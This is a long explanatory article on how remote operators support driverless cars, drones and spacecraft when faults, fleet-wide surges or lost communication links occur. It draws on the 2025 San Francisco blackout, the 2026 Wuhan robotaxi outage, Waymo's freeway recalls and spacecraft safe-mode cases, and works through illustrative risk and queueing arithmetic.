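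In most of the cases they examined, the car could start its maneuver safely and reach a minimal risk condition. Many paths then led to a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. In a few, the car would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits. This is a problem for any system in which staff wait for the car to send a help request, because a car that hasn't detected its fault won't send one. Kröger and Brettin raise the possibility that someone outside the car should monitor it continuously, which is roughly the fleet manager's job in Wolf and colleagues' scheme.

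The trees give no probabilities, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. They revealed some practical improvements, including smarter door locks and protection against passengers accidentally touching the controls and switching off the automation.

### Stuck in a motorway lane

For example, one of a car's two power supplies may fail on a motorway. The car can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, but it has no backup power. A broken-down lorry is blocking the shoulder beside it, so it stops in the right-hand lane, 20 metres before the shoulder is clear again. The operator can leave the car there until a recovery crew arrives, send it back into traffic, or help it drive slowly to the shoulder.

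Returning to full speed is hard to justify because the car might be unable to steer or make a controlled stop if the second supply failed at 30 m/s. The remaining options are to wait or to drive slowly. Kröger and Brettin see a strong reason to get a car out of a motorway lane, but they warn of a dropped connection and a swerve. Drivers who have begun to steer around the stationary car may also not expect it to move.

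Waymo has built a tool for a similar situation that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move from the lane beside the shoulder onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and a fixed steering angle. At that speed, covering 20 metres takes about 22 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 670 metres. The operator would need to know that the road behind was clear for at least that distance, or ask the police to hold back traffic. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same move would take less than five seconds, but the operator would have less time to correct a mistake.

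By February 2026, no Waymo agent had used the tool outside training, and agents may have few chances to use it soon. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on November 11, 2026. Waymo also temporarily restricted freeway trips in its other markets.

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the wait. Suppose another vehicle has a 0.1% chance per minute of hitting the car in the lane, and a 0.002% chance per minute of hitting it on the shoulder. Suppose the move itself carries a 1% risk of a crash, and that there is a 10% chance the car will break down on the way and be as exposed as before. If the crew needs *T* minutes, the approximate risks in percent are:

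*staying = 0.1T*

*moving = 1 + (0.1 × 0.1T) + (0.9 × 0.002T)*

With a 30-minute wait, the risk is 3% for staying and about 1.35% for moving, so the operator should move the car. With a 5-minute wait, the risk is 0.5% for staying and about 1.06% for moving, so the operator should leave it there. The risks are equal at roughly 11 minutes. The operator therefore needs a reliable arrival time from the recovery crew as well as a diagnosis of the car. If the police can close the lane quickly, waiting becomes much safer.

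Now suppose that society accepts a risk of no more than 0.1% from such an incident. With a 30-minute wait, both choices far exceed that limit, so the operator can only pick the less risky one. Kröger and Brettin warn that operators may face this dilemma and that it could cause legal problems. They give no actual values, and the risk levels in their diagrams are only illustrations. A real operator would have to compare the risks without reliable numbers, within seconds or minutes, while traffic approached.

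The operator has more time if the vehicle has stopped on a city street or a motorway shoulder. City traffic is slower, and drivers there are more used to going around stopped vehicles. On a motorway shoulder, the operator may reasonably leave the car where it is even after the fault has cleared, because merging from a standstill into fast traffic could be riskier than waiting.

Kröger and Brettin would rather prevent the dilemma than leave it to the operator. They suggest restricting a car's operational design domain to places where it could stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive elsewhere. This would keep many cars off motorways that lack a usable shoulder. They also suggest letting a faulty car drive a little farther before it stops, which would help the car with one remaining power supply, but not a car whose fault requires it to stop at once.

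## What happens when a whole fleet needs help at once?

A company can run thousands of driverless cars with a small remote staff as long as the cars need help at different times and for different reasons. On the evening of December 20, 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed help for the same reason.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes paid rides in driverless cars, give the fullest account of what the cars did. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on January 30. Two weeks later, SFMTA filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also on behalf of the city's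 police, fire and emergency management departments.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, though some accounts of a later city hearing mistakenly give 1,500 as the number of stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which left up to 64 cars that people had to retrieve in person. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesman said the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. According to city records, first responders moved at least four.

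The count of stops is a poor measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. A two-minute stop also counts the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo treats the detailed records, including durations, as confidential.

City records include some of the worst cases. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic, and they had to move it to make room for more units. A disabled Waymo later stopped an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo was blocking a fire unit on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

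Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatch center handled 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had during an emergency in June 2025.

The city also identified 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos were blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes the true number of incidents was much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it can't easily distinguish the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

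### Why the cars waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and most of them did. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited at the junction until somebody answered. From about 5 p.m. the requests far exceeded their usual number, and the agents fell behind. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

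During the blackout, slow replies did harm because a car waiting for advice could be blocking an ambulance. The companies' argument that a slow reply only delays the car holds for a single car on a quiet street.

Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Level 3 may be a better label than Level 4 for a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not pause.

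Philip Koopman told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began.

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at noon, so it had several hours to consider how many confirmations its agents could handle if the outage lasted into the evening. One blocked street at 2:20 p.m. would hardly have justified stopping the whole service, but Koopman's charge still seems fair, with the qualification that the software and the staffing failed together. The cars were designed to depend on prompt answers that the company could not guarantee.

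### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests it received per minute, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 30 agents each take one minute per request. Together they clear 30 requests a minute. If 40 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and a new request has to wait for the agents to work through everything ahead of it:

*backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes since the surge began*

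*wait for a new request = backlog ÷ answers per minute*

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 55 | 550 | 18.3 minutes |

Although the staff in this example can answer three-quarters of the requests, after six minutes new requests wait long enough to count as stops under the commission's two-minute rule. After half an hour, every car that asks for help waits 10 minutes.

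When a company responds late, delays continue long after it acts. If 10 more agents start work after half an hour, the backlog stops growing, but 300 cars are still waiting and a new request takes 7.5 minutes. If requests instead fall to 20 a minute at that point, the original agents need another 30 minutes to catch up. If the company had achieved the same drop after six minutes, the agents would have caught up in another six.

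Waiting cars can also cause new requests, because they block junctions and create situations that are hard for other cars to interpret. If every 100 waiting cars produce two extra requests a minute, the backlog after half an hour is just over 400 cars instead of 300, and it keeps growing faster.

Agents can't clear the backlog faster by each helping several cars at once, because they would have to reorient themselves every time they switched cars. If switching added 15 seconds to each one-minute request, the 30 agents would clear 24 requests a minute instead of 30. After half an hour, the backlog would be 480 cars, and the wait for a new request would double to 20 minutes.

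### Why a small staff is usually enough

If each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs a one-minute answer once every 150 minutes on average (these numbers are again invented), the agents receive an average of 20 requests a minute. Thirty agents, or one for every 100 cars, are plenty if the cars run into trouble independently. More than 30 requests then arrive in only about one minute out of 74, and the agents can usually clear the excess in the next minute or two.

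Larger fleets even seem to need fewer people per car. A fleet of 300 such cars would average two requests a minute, but requests vary more relative to their average in a small fleet, so it would need about five agents, or one for every 60 cars, to avoid overload about as reliably. A growing company can therefore cut its staff per car without noticeably worse service on normal days.

Suppose a blackout causes 800 of the 3,000 cars to ask for help every half hour, while the rest ask as often as before. The 800 cars send about 27 requests a minute and the others about 15, or roughly 41 in total. The staff can no longer keep up, even though nearly three-quarters of the fleet is unaffected. Without a shared cause, requests would practically never average 41 a minute over half an hour.

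The cars in a fleet share streets, a mobile network, staff and a software version, so one failure can affect many of them at once, just as losing a shared power supply can disable two braking channels. In a larger fleet, independent problems arise at a steadier rate, but a shared problem affects more cars. San Francisco's filing therefore asks for requirements that grow with the size of the fleet.

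### Which car should get an answer first?

When requests outnumber agents, the order in which agents answer them matters. Answering them in order of arrival is simple but doesn't account for what each car is blocking. In the example with 300 cars waiting, one that stopped in front of an ambulance would wait 10 minutes. Helping it first would take one agent a minute and delay the other cars by about two seconds each.

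To do this, the company has to know which car is in front of the ambulance, and the car may not be able to detect that itself. San Francisco's dispatchers could identify the car, but they were on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the first responder hotline. Any system for ranking requests needs a separate channel for people with urgent information, staffed so that a surge in requests from the cars can't tie it up.

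Agents could instead answer the quickest requests first. Suppose one agent has a five-minute problem and five ten-second questions, each from a different car. If the agent starts with the long problem, the six cars wait an average of 267 seconds before their turn. If the agent leaves it until last, they wait an average of 25 seconds. This order clears junctions quickly, but in a continuing surge, new short questions could keep delaying the hardest case, which may be the car blocking a fire station.

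Cars can also block one another. After seeing pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis, Smith suggested that the company might need to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software handles each car's request separately. If ten cars are stuck in single file and agents answer the nine at the back first, they use nine minutes of staff time without getting any car moving. Some of those nine may then need help again because the scene has changed by the time the road clears.

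Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith considered three possible causes: a loss of wireless communication, cars that rejected every suggestion, and poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than staff could handle. Waymo's explanation makes the first two less likely as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether better sorting would have helped much or there were too few agents. The company told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

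### Waymo's fixes and the city's demands

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross with fewer confirmations. The second change could help more. If it eliminated half of the 40 requests a minute in the invented example, 30 agents could handle the rest and no backlog would form.

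It also gives up part of a safeguard, since Waymo introduced the confirmations to catch cars that were about to make a mistake. In a long blackout, police may direct traffic by hand at some dark junctions, as they did in San Francisco. Waymo later recalled its software over how cars respond to officers at such junctions, and completed the update on November 6, 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes one collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

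At the March hearing, Waymo apologized and took responsibility for the gaps in communication. It said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but declined to disclose how many people it had added, how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote operators it had. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company forecasts demand for remote assistance and adjusts the supply. But forecasts based on ordinary days are unlikely to help much with a surge like this one.

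San Francisco asked state regulators to require every company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and update it as the fleet or service area grows. Companies would also have to test their plans with the city in discussion exercises and, if asked, on the road. They would have to share the number, length and location of stops. City departments wanted the "avoid the area" messages they send during emergencies to go directly into Waymo's software. A Waymo manager said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing. Missy Cummings of George Mason University went further, arguing that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

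One demand already had a basis in California law, which required companies to have, by July 1, 2026, a line on which first responders could reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call was more than 100 times as long as that limit.

The next large stoppage in the city came three days after that deadline and had a different cause. Crowds and traffic after the July 4 fireworks left dozens of Waymos stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). At one junction, a line of Waymos sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, and the human drivers behind them were slow to realize they had to pass, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches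 Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

A map of blacked-out regions could not have helped with that. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for unusual events before they deploy their cars, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The July stoppage strengthens the case for general emergency plans, since a company that has fixed the cause of one surge can still be unprepared for a surge with a different cause.

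### Wuhan: cars that nobody could advise

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports around 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

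One passenger's screen displayed a message saying that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Passengers could open the doors, but others were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Their cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides, as the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reported. Some passengers spent nearly two hours inside, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

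Police gave the preliminary cause as a system failure and said nobody was hurt. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site 100 days later, says the cars lost communication with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. This is a journalist's account rather than an official finding, but it would explain why so many cars stopped together in such bad places. Each car would have followed its instructions, which suited one car with a broken connection much better than 100 cars on elevated roads.

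More remote agents would probably have helped little, because people had to travel to the cars. Suppose a company has 10 field crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach a car, drive it away and be ready for the next. Together they clear 30 cars an hour, so the last of 100 cars would wait about three hours and 20 minutes, even if traffic jams didn't slow the crews. Thirty agents answering one-minute questions could deal with 100 requests in under four minutes. These numbers are invented too, but they show why San Francisco's small number of retrievals could cause a large share of its worst delays, and why a promise of staff within five minutes is hard to keep for 100 cars.

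By late April, Chinese authorities had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The halt extended beyond Baidu and prevented companies from adding driverless taxis to their fleets, starting new pilot projects or expanding to more cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended during the investigation, and on July 9 most of its cars there were still in parking lots under covers. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

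### Taking the cars off the road

Suspending a service prevents new trips but leaves cars on the streets. In San Francisco, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It had started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power.

Sending every car home at once could make a surge worse, because the cars would have to cross more dark junctions on the way. If 600 cars each crossed five and asked for confirmation at one in ten junctions, they would send 300 more requests, enough to occupy the 30 agents from the earlier example for 10 minutes. Parking nearby avoids most of these requests, if there is space. Both options are easier before the streets fill up, which is another reason to suspend service early.

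A company can sometimes withdraw its cars from one kind of road and keep them running elsewhere. Waymo did this repeatedly in 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. The cars shared a fault that they often didn't detect, so the company couldn't rely on them to request help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June. Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) cover the events in the autumn.

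| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software in June |
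| October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed freeway lanes eight times | On November 6, Waymo made a change to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars |

The June update was supposed to help the cars recognize construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It also changed how the software weighed competing dangers, because some cars had entered closed lanes while avoiding other hazards. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

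California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban on November 11, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, reports that a spokesman dated the first incident to November 5, but the recall describes three cars entering closed lanes after the change on November 6. Either the DMV's date is wrong or there were two similar incidents within a few days, but in either case the June update had not ended the fault.

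In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that the incident with the highway patrol was a failure to understand other people. A driver who had never seen police cars weave across the lanes to slow traffic would probably still stay behind them.

Waymo filed the new recall on November 19. Because Waymo owns the cars and delivers the remedy as software, it didn't need to send them to a garage and could keep them working on city streets. On November 20 the remedy for closed lanes was still in development, so the only safeguard was keeping the cars off freeways. Nobody had been hurt. Withdrawing from freeways was much easier than clearing San Francisco's dark junctions, because the company could change every car's permitted routes without fetching any of them.

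Showing that the next update works will be harder. There were eight entries in the 37 days up to November 6, or about one every 4.6 days. If entries happened independently at that rate, there would be a 5% chance of two weeks without one even after an update that did nothing. Two quiet weeks would therefore be only modest evidence that the update had helped, and would not prove that the fault was gone. The entries also came in clusters, with seven cars on one day in May and three on one day in November, which makes a quiet period even weaker evidence.

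The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can't gather that evidence from driverless trips on California's freeways during the ban, but it told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for traffic cones.

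## What happens when the link to the system is lost?

The driverless taxis that stopped in Wuhan had reportedly lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. A *lost link* is the loss of the communication path between a system and its operators. People then can't direct the system, can't see what it is doing, or both, so it has to follow instructions prepared in advance.

The right instructions for a lost link depend mainly on how long the machine can wait. A spacecraft can usually wait for days or weeks while engineers on Earth look for the fault. A car can stop within seconds, but it can't stay in a traffic lane for long without risking a collision. An aircraft can wait only as long as its fuel or battery keeps it in the air.

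### Giving controllers the plan before takeoff

The link to an uncrewed aircraft consists of an uplink, which carries the pilot's commands, and a downlink, which reports the aircraft's condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers the link lost if either fails. It issued a notice, *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), telling air traffic controllers how to respond, and later moved the text into their standing orders.

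CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a page for student pilots, lists hovering, returning home and landing as common automatic responses. Larger aircraft may also continue along their route or circle at a chosen point. Continuing keeps the aircraft where everyone expects it, but may take it farther from the antenna it needs. Circling gives the pilot time to restore the link, but uses fuel. Returning can restore a link lost because of distance or terrain, though the aircraft may have to turn across other traffic. Landing at once removes the danger to other aircraft, but is safe only if the ground below is clear.

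The operator has to choose a lost-link procedure before takeoff. At a minimum, the FAA wants it to include a route, altitudes, points at which to circle, a way for people to communicate, and places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. Controllers must have this information at their desks in its simplest form.

When the link drops, the aircraft's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, can automatically switch to code 7400. The controller looks up the procedure for that flight. Because the controller can't ask the aircraft to turn, they coordinate with others to move other traffic out of its path. If the aircraft departs from its procedure, the controller follows the rules for a possible emergency.

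Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reports that the UK chose a new code, 7400, effective May 7, 2026, for drones that lose their link while flying beyond their pilot's sight. The existing code for radio failure in crewed aircraft, 7600, implies that a pilot can still see and steer. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, had not yet recognized 7400.

*Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, says a lost-link procedure should be predictable to other traffic, flexible enough for varied situations, and certain to end in a safe landing even if the weather changes. These aims can conflict. For example, a return route that was clear in the morning may lead through a thunderstorm by evening. If the aircraft worked out its own detour, it would avoid the storm, but controllers would no longer know where it was going. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace,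 the industry guidance DO-400 is meant to make lost-link procedures as straightforward as those for radio failure. At the time of the site's report, the FAA had not yet formally considered it.

### Ending a flight on purpose

*Flight termination* means deliberately ending a flight when the link is unrecoverable, the aircraft is out of control, or another failure makes it unsafe to continue. It is the last resort, and the aircraft may be destroyed. Planning ahead lets the operator choose empty ground or water for the aircraft to come down on.

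A termination command can't reach the aircraft over a lost link, so the aircraft must either carry the instruction on board or have a second, independent link for it. It must also begin termination while it has enough fuel to reach the chosen place. A procedure that keeps it circling until the tank is empty makes this last resort unavailable.

Lost-link procedures also tend to assume that the aircraft itself works. On April 25, 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze. The checklist required the pilot to match the controls on a second console to those on the first before switching, but according to the NTSB's investigation, the pilot switched without doing so. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

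The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He shut down the ground station so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact returned. The aircraft couldn't climb without engine power, so it sank below the line of sight needed for radio contact and crashed. Nobody was injured. A special transponder code would not have helped controllers track its descent, because the aircraft had switched off its transponder to save battery power.

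Cutting the link was a reasonable thing to try for someone who suspected the ground equipment, where the trouble had in fact started. But without the link, no one could turn the fuel back on.

### Why a spacecraft has to protect itself

Even a working link can be too slow when a spacecraft is far away. A radio signal takes about 11 minutes to travel 200 million kilometres, and more than an hour to reach Earth from Saturn. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) deal with this delay. In one example, a valve fails to close after the spacecraft has raised the pressure in its fuel tanks. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth.

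JPL's general rule is to automate a response only if people can't respond in time or it isn't practical for them to. Even then, diagnosis and the return to normal work remain the job of people on the ground. The spacecraft only has to get itself into a condition in which it can survive while they think. This condition is *safe mode*, and a typical spacecraft reaches it in five steps:

1. **Detect the fault.** A monitoring program compares a measurement, such as voltage, with a preset limit. It may require several bad readings in a row, so that a brief glitch doesn't set off a response.
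2. **Shed load.** The spacecraft turns off its instruments and anything else it doesn't need to survive.
3. **Point at the Sun.** It turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature within limits and, if it uses solar power, keeps light on its panels.
4. **Open a path to Earth.** It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam needs less accurate pointing but carries data slowly.
5. **Wait.** It cancels its stored list of tasks and listens for commands.

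Safe mode needs a working computer, so after a severe power failure a spacecraft must restore power before it can enter safe mode. If one of Cassini's three nuclear generators short-circuited, the power system would isolate all three, disconnect equipment to reduce the load, restore a steady voltage and restart the essential equipment. The main computer could then reconnect the two healthy generators and start safe mode.

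Even a spacecraft can't always stop and wait. If it stopped to protect itself while braking into orbit around a planet, it could fly past and never get another chance. Morgan explains that completing such a critical event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety.

### The command-loss timer

Safe mode doesn't help if the spacecraft can't receive the commands that would end it. From on board, a broken receiver looks the same as operators having nothing to send, because in both cases no commands arrive. JPL handles this with a *command-loss timer*, which counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and restarts whenever a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a failure on the spacecraft and begins trying alternatives.

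Cassini's first step was to enter safe mode and point its main antenna at the Sun. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees from the Sun, so this also pointed the antenna roughly at Earth. The spacecraft then waited 15 hours. A signal and its reply take more than two hours at that distance, so operators had time for several attempts to restore contact.

If no command got through, Cassini swapped parts of its radio system for their backups, waited five to seven hours, and tried another combination. At the end of the sequence it switched to its second main computer and started again. Engineers design almost every other fault response to stop after its final action, so that a false alarm can't keep it running forever. This response repeats until a command arrives, because if it stopped before then, the spacecraft would be lost for good.

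The length of the timer is a compromise. A short timer could interrupt the mission needlessly when the ground station has a busy week, while a long one delays the first attempt at repair, which is harmless only if the spacecraft has power in the meantime.

### Juice, recovered in 20 hours

On July 16, 2025, the European Space Agency (ESA) failed to make contact with Juice, its probe on the way to Jupiter. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025) recounts the recovery. A second ground station also received no signal, so the fault was on board. The engineers first feared that several system failures had put Juice into survival mode, in which it would spin slowly and sweep its antenna past Earth once an hour. They found no hourly signal, so they began to suspect the communications equipment.

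Juice would reset automatically in 14 days. Waiting would still have left about a month before its flyby of Venus on August 31, but the team needed the time to prepare. They decided to send commands blind, aiming at where Juice should be and hoping one of its backup antennas would pick them up.

Juice was about 200 million kilometres away, on the far side of the Sun, so the team had to wait 22 minutes to learn whether each attempt had worked. Six commands to turn the antenna back towards Earth failed. After almost 20 hours, a command to switch on the signal amplifier got a reply.

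The amplifier had stayed off because of a timing error. The software that controlled it used a counter that returned to zero every 16 months, and had happened to use the counter just as it reset. Every system was healthy, which probably explains why Juice hadn't entered survival mode. In the FAA's terms, Juice had lost its downlink but kept its uplink, so the engineers could still control the spacecraft, although they had no way of knowing this for most of a day.

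### MAVEN and Proba-3

NASA's Mars orbiter MAVEN was working normally when it passed behind the planet on December 6, 2025, but ground stations detected no signal when it came out. Engineers later recovered a fragment of data from recordings of the radio signals, which indicated that MAVEN was in safe mode and spinning unusually fast. According to *Space.com*'s *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*, it was making about 2.7 turns a minute, and its batteries probably drained over several hours. Controllers spent months trying to restore contact and sent commands to reboot the computers.

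A review board concluded that MAVEN's spin had drained the batteries and cut power to the communications system, and NASA declared the spacecraft unrecoverable on June 3, 2026. The board was still investigating the root cause and expected to report later in the year. MAVEN had correctly entered safe mode, but that mode relies on sunlight and can't last if the spacecraft can't keep its panels pointed at the Sun. A command-loss timer set to several days, like Cassini's, would run too long to help a spacecraft with only several hours of power.

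ESA's Proba-3 mission had a similar failure two months later, with a better outcome. The mission uses two spacecraft in Earth orbit. One blocks the Sun so that the other, the Coronagraph, can photograph the Sun's outer atmosphere. ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) reports that an anomaly on the weekend of February 14–15 made the Coronagraph lose its orientation and kept it from entering safe mode. Its solar panel turned away from the Sun and its battery ran down. It fell back to a survival mode that kept minimal electronics on but sent nothing to Earth. The spacecraft also drifted, so operators also had to find it.

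Redwire, which supplied the onboard computer for Proba-3's Coronagraph spacecraft, says the team tested at least four theories without success before locating the spacecraft in images. The team then measured its rotation from the ground, which allowed them to predict when its solar panel would next face the Sun. ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) reported that a ground station in Spain received data from the spacecraft after more than a month of silence. The blog Behind the Black quotes the mission manager as saying that engineers later fixed the root cause with a software patch.

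The Coronagraph survived even though it failed to reach safe mode, while the spacecraft that did reach it was lost. The Coronagraph's advantages were that its rotation eventually brought sunlight back to its solar panel and that it was close enough for people to photograph from the ground.

### Driving a car over a link that may fail

A command-loss timer for a remotely driven car has to run for a fraction of a second rather than days, because at 80 km/h the car travels 22 metres every second. But mobile connections are often interrupted briefly, and a car that stopped each time would be a hazard. Slowing down as the connection weakens gives the car more time to distinguish a brief interruption from a real loss.

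The response after that is harder to design. Brettin and colleagues consider a driverless car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and asks a remote operator for help. The operator starts guiding it through, but the connection drops halfway. The car needed the operator because its own driving system wasn't designed for roadworks, so nobody can rely on that system as a backup to choose a safe stop among the cones and workers.

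Companies often reduce the risk of losing the link by allowing remote driving only where the network is good. Even duplicate connections can't guarantee a link, because the manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Another proposal is to keep a clear corridor ahead of the car so that it has room to brake if the link fails.

Brettin and colleagues would permit remote operation, whether driving or assistance, only where the vehicle could still perform a minimal risk maneuver without any connection. A separate onboard system would perform only that maneuver, whereas ISO's standard makes it a function of the automated driving system. In one example from Brettin and colleagues, the driving system can handle a dry motorway at 80 km/h, and the separate system can also handle rain but not snow. A remote operator could then take over when it rained in summer,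 but the authorities might refuse a permit for winter.

The proposal turns a promise about the network into a requirement for the car, which engineers can test. It also removes much of the appeal of remote driving, which companies often present as a way to go where the automation can't, because the stopping system must handle rain or roadworks well enough to stop safely in them without human help. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a Level 4 system, though one with a narrower task.

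A German regulation of July 2025 permits remotely driven vehicles in defined areas, taking network coverage, weather and traffic into account. It requires a function that performs a minimal risk maneuver but doesn't specify in detail how the function must work.

### A tunnel and a narrow bridge

Suppose a remote operator is driving a car through a tunnel at 80 km/h because roadworks have changed the lanes. The tunnel has no shoulder, but it has a lay-by every 400 metres. The link fails just after the car passes one. Braking at 3 m/s², the car could stop in its lane in a little over 7 seconds. Reaching the next lay-by would take about 22 seconds, and the stopping system would have to steer through the altered lanes the whole way.

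Stopping in the lane is a poor choice in a tunnel, where the car may block fire engines and its passengers have nowhere safe to walk. If the car stops in a spot with no signal, it may also never regain the link.

Whether the tunnel passes the test depends on where the car is allowed to stop. Brettin and colleagues require an "adequate" minimal risk condition but leave its design to others. If stopping in the lane is adequate, the rule excludes almost no roads. Smith raises this objection to calling every attainable stop a minimal risk condition. If the car has to reach a lay-by or the exit, the rule excludes this tunnel for any car that can't steer itself there, even if the phone signal inside is excellent.

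A car travelling at 10 mph takes about 13 seconds to cross a 60-metre single-lane bridge where traffic from the two sides takes turns. If the link drops halfway across and the car stops, it will block both directions. Finishing the crossing would take less than 7 more seconds, but if the car can do that alone, it is unclear why it needed an operator.

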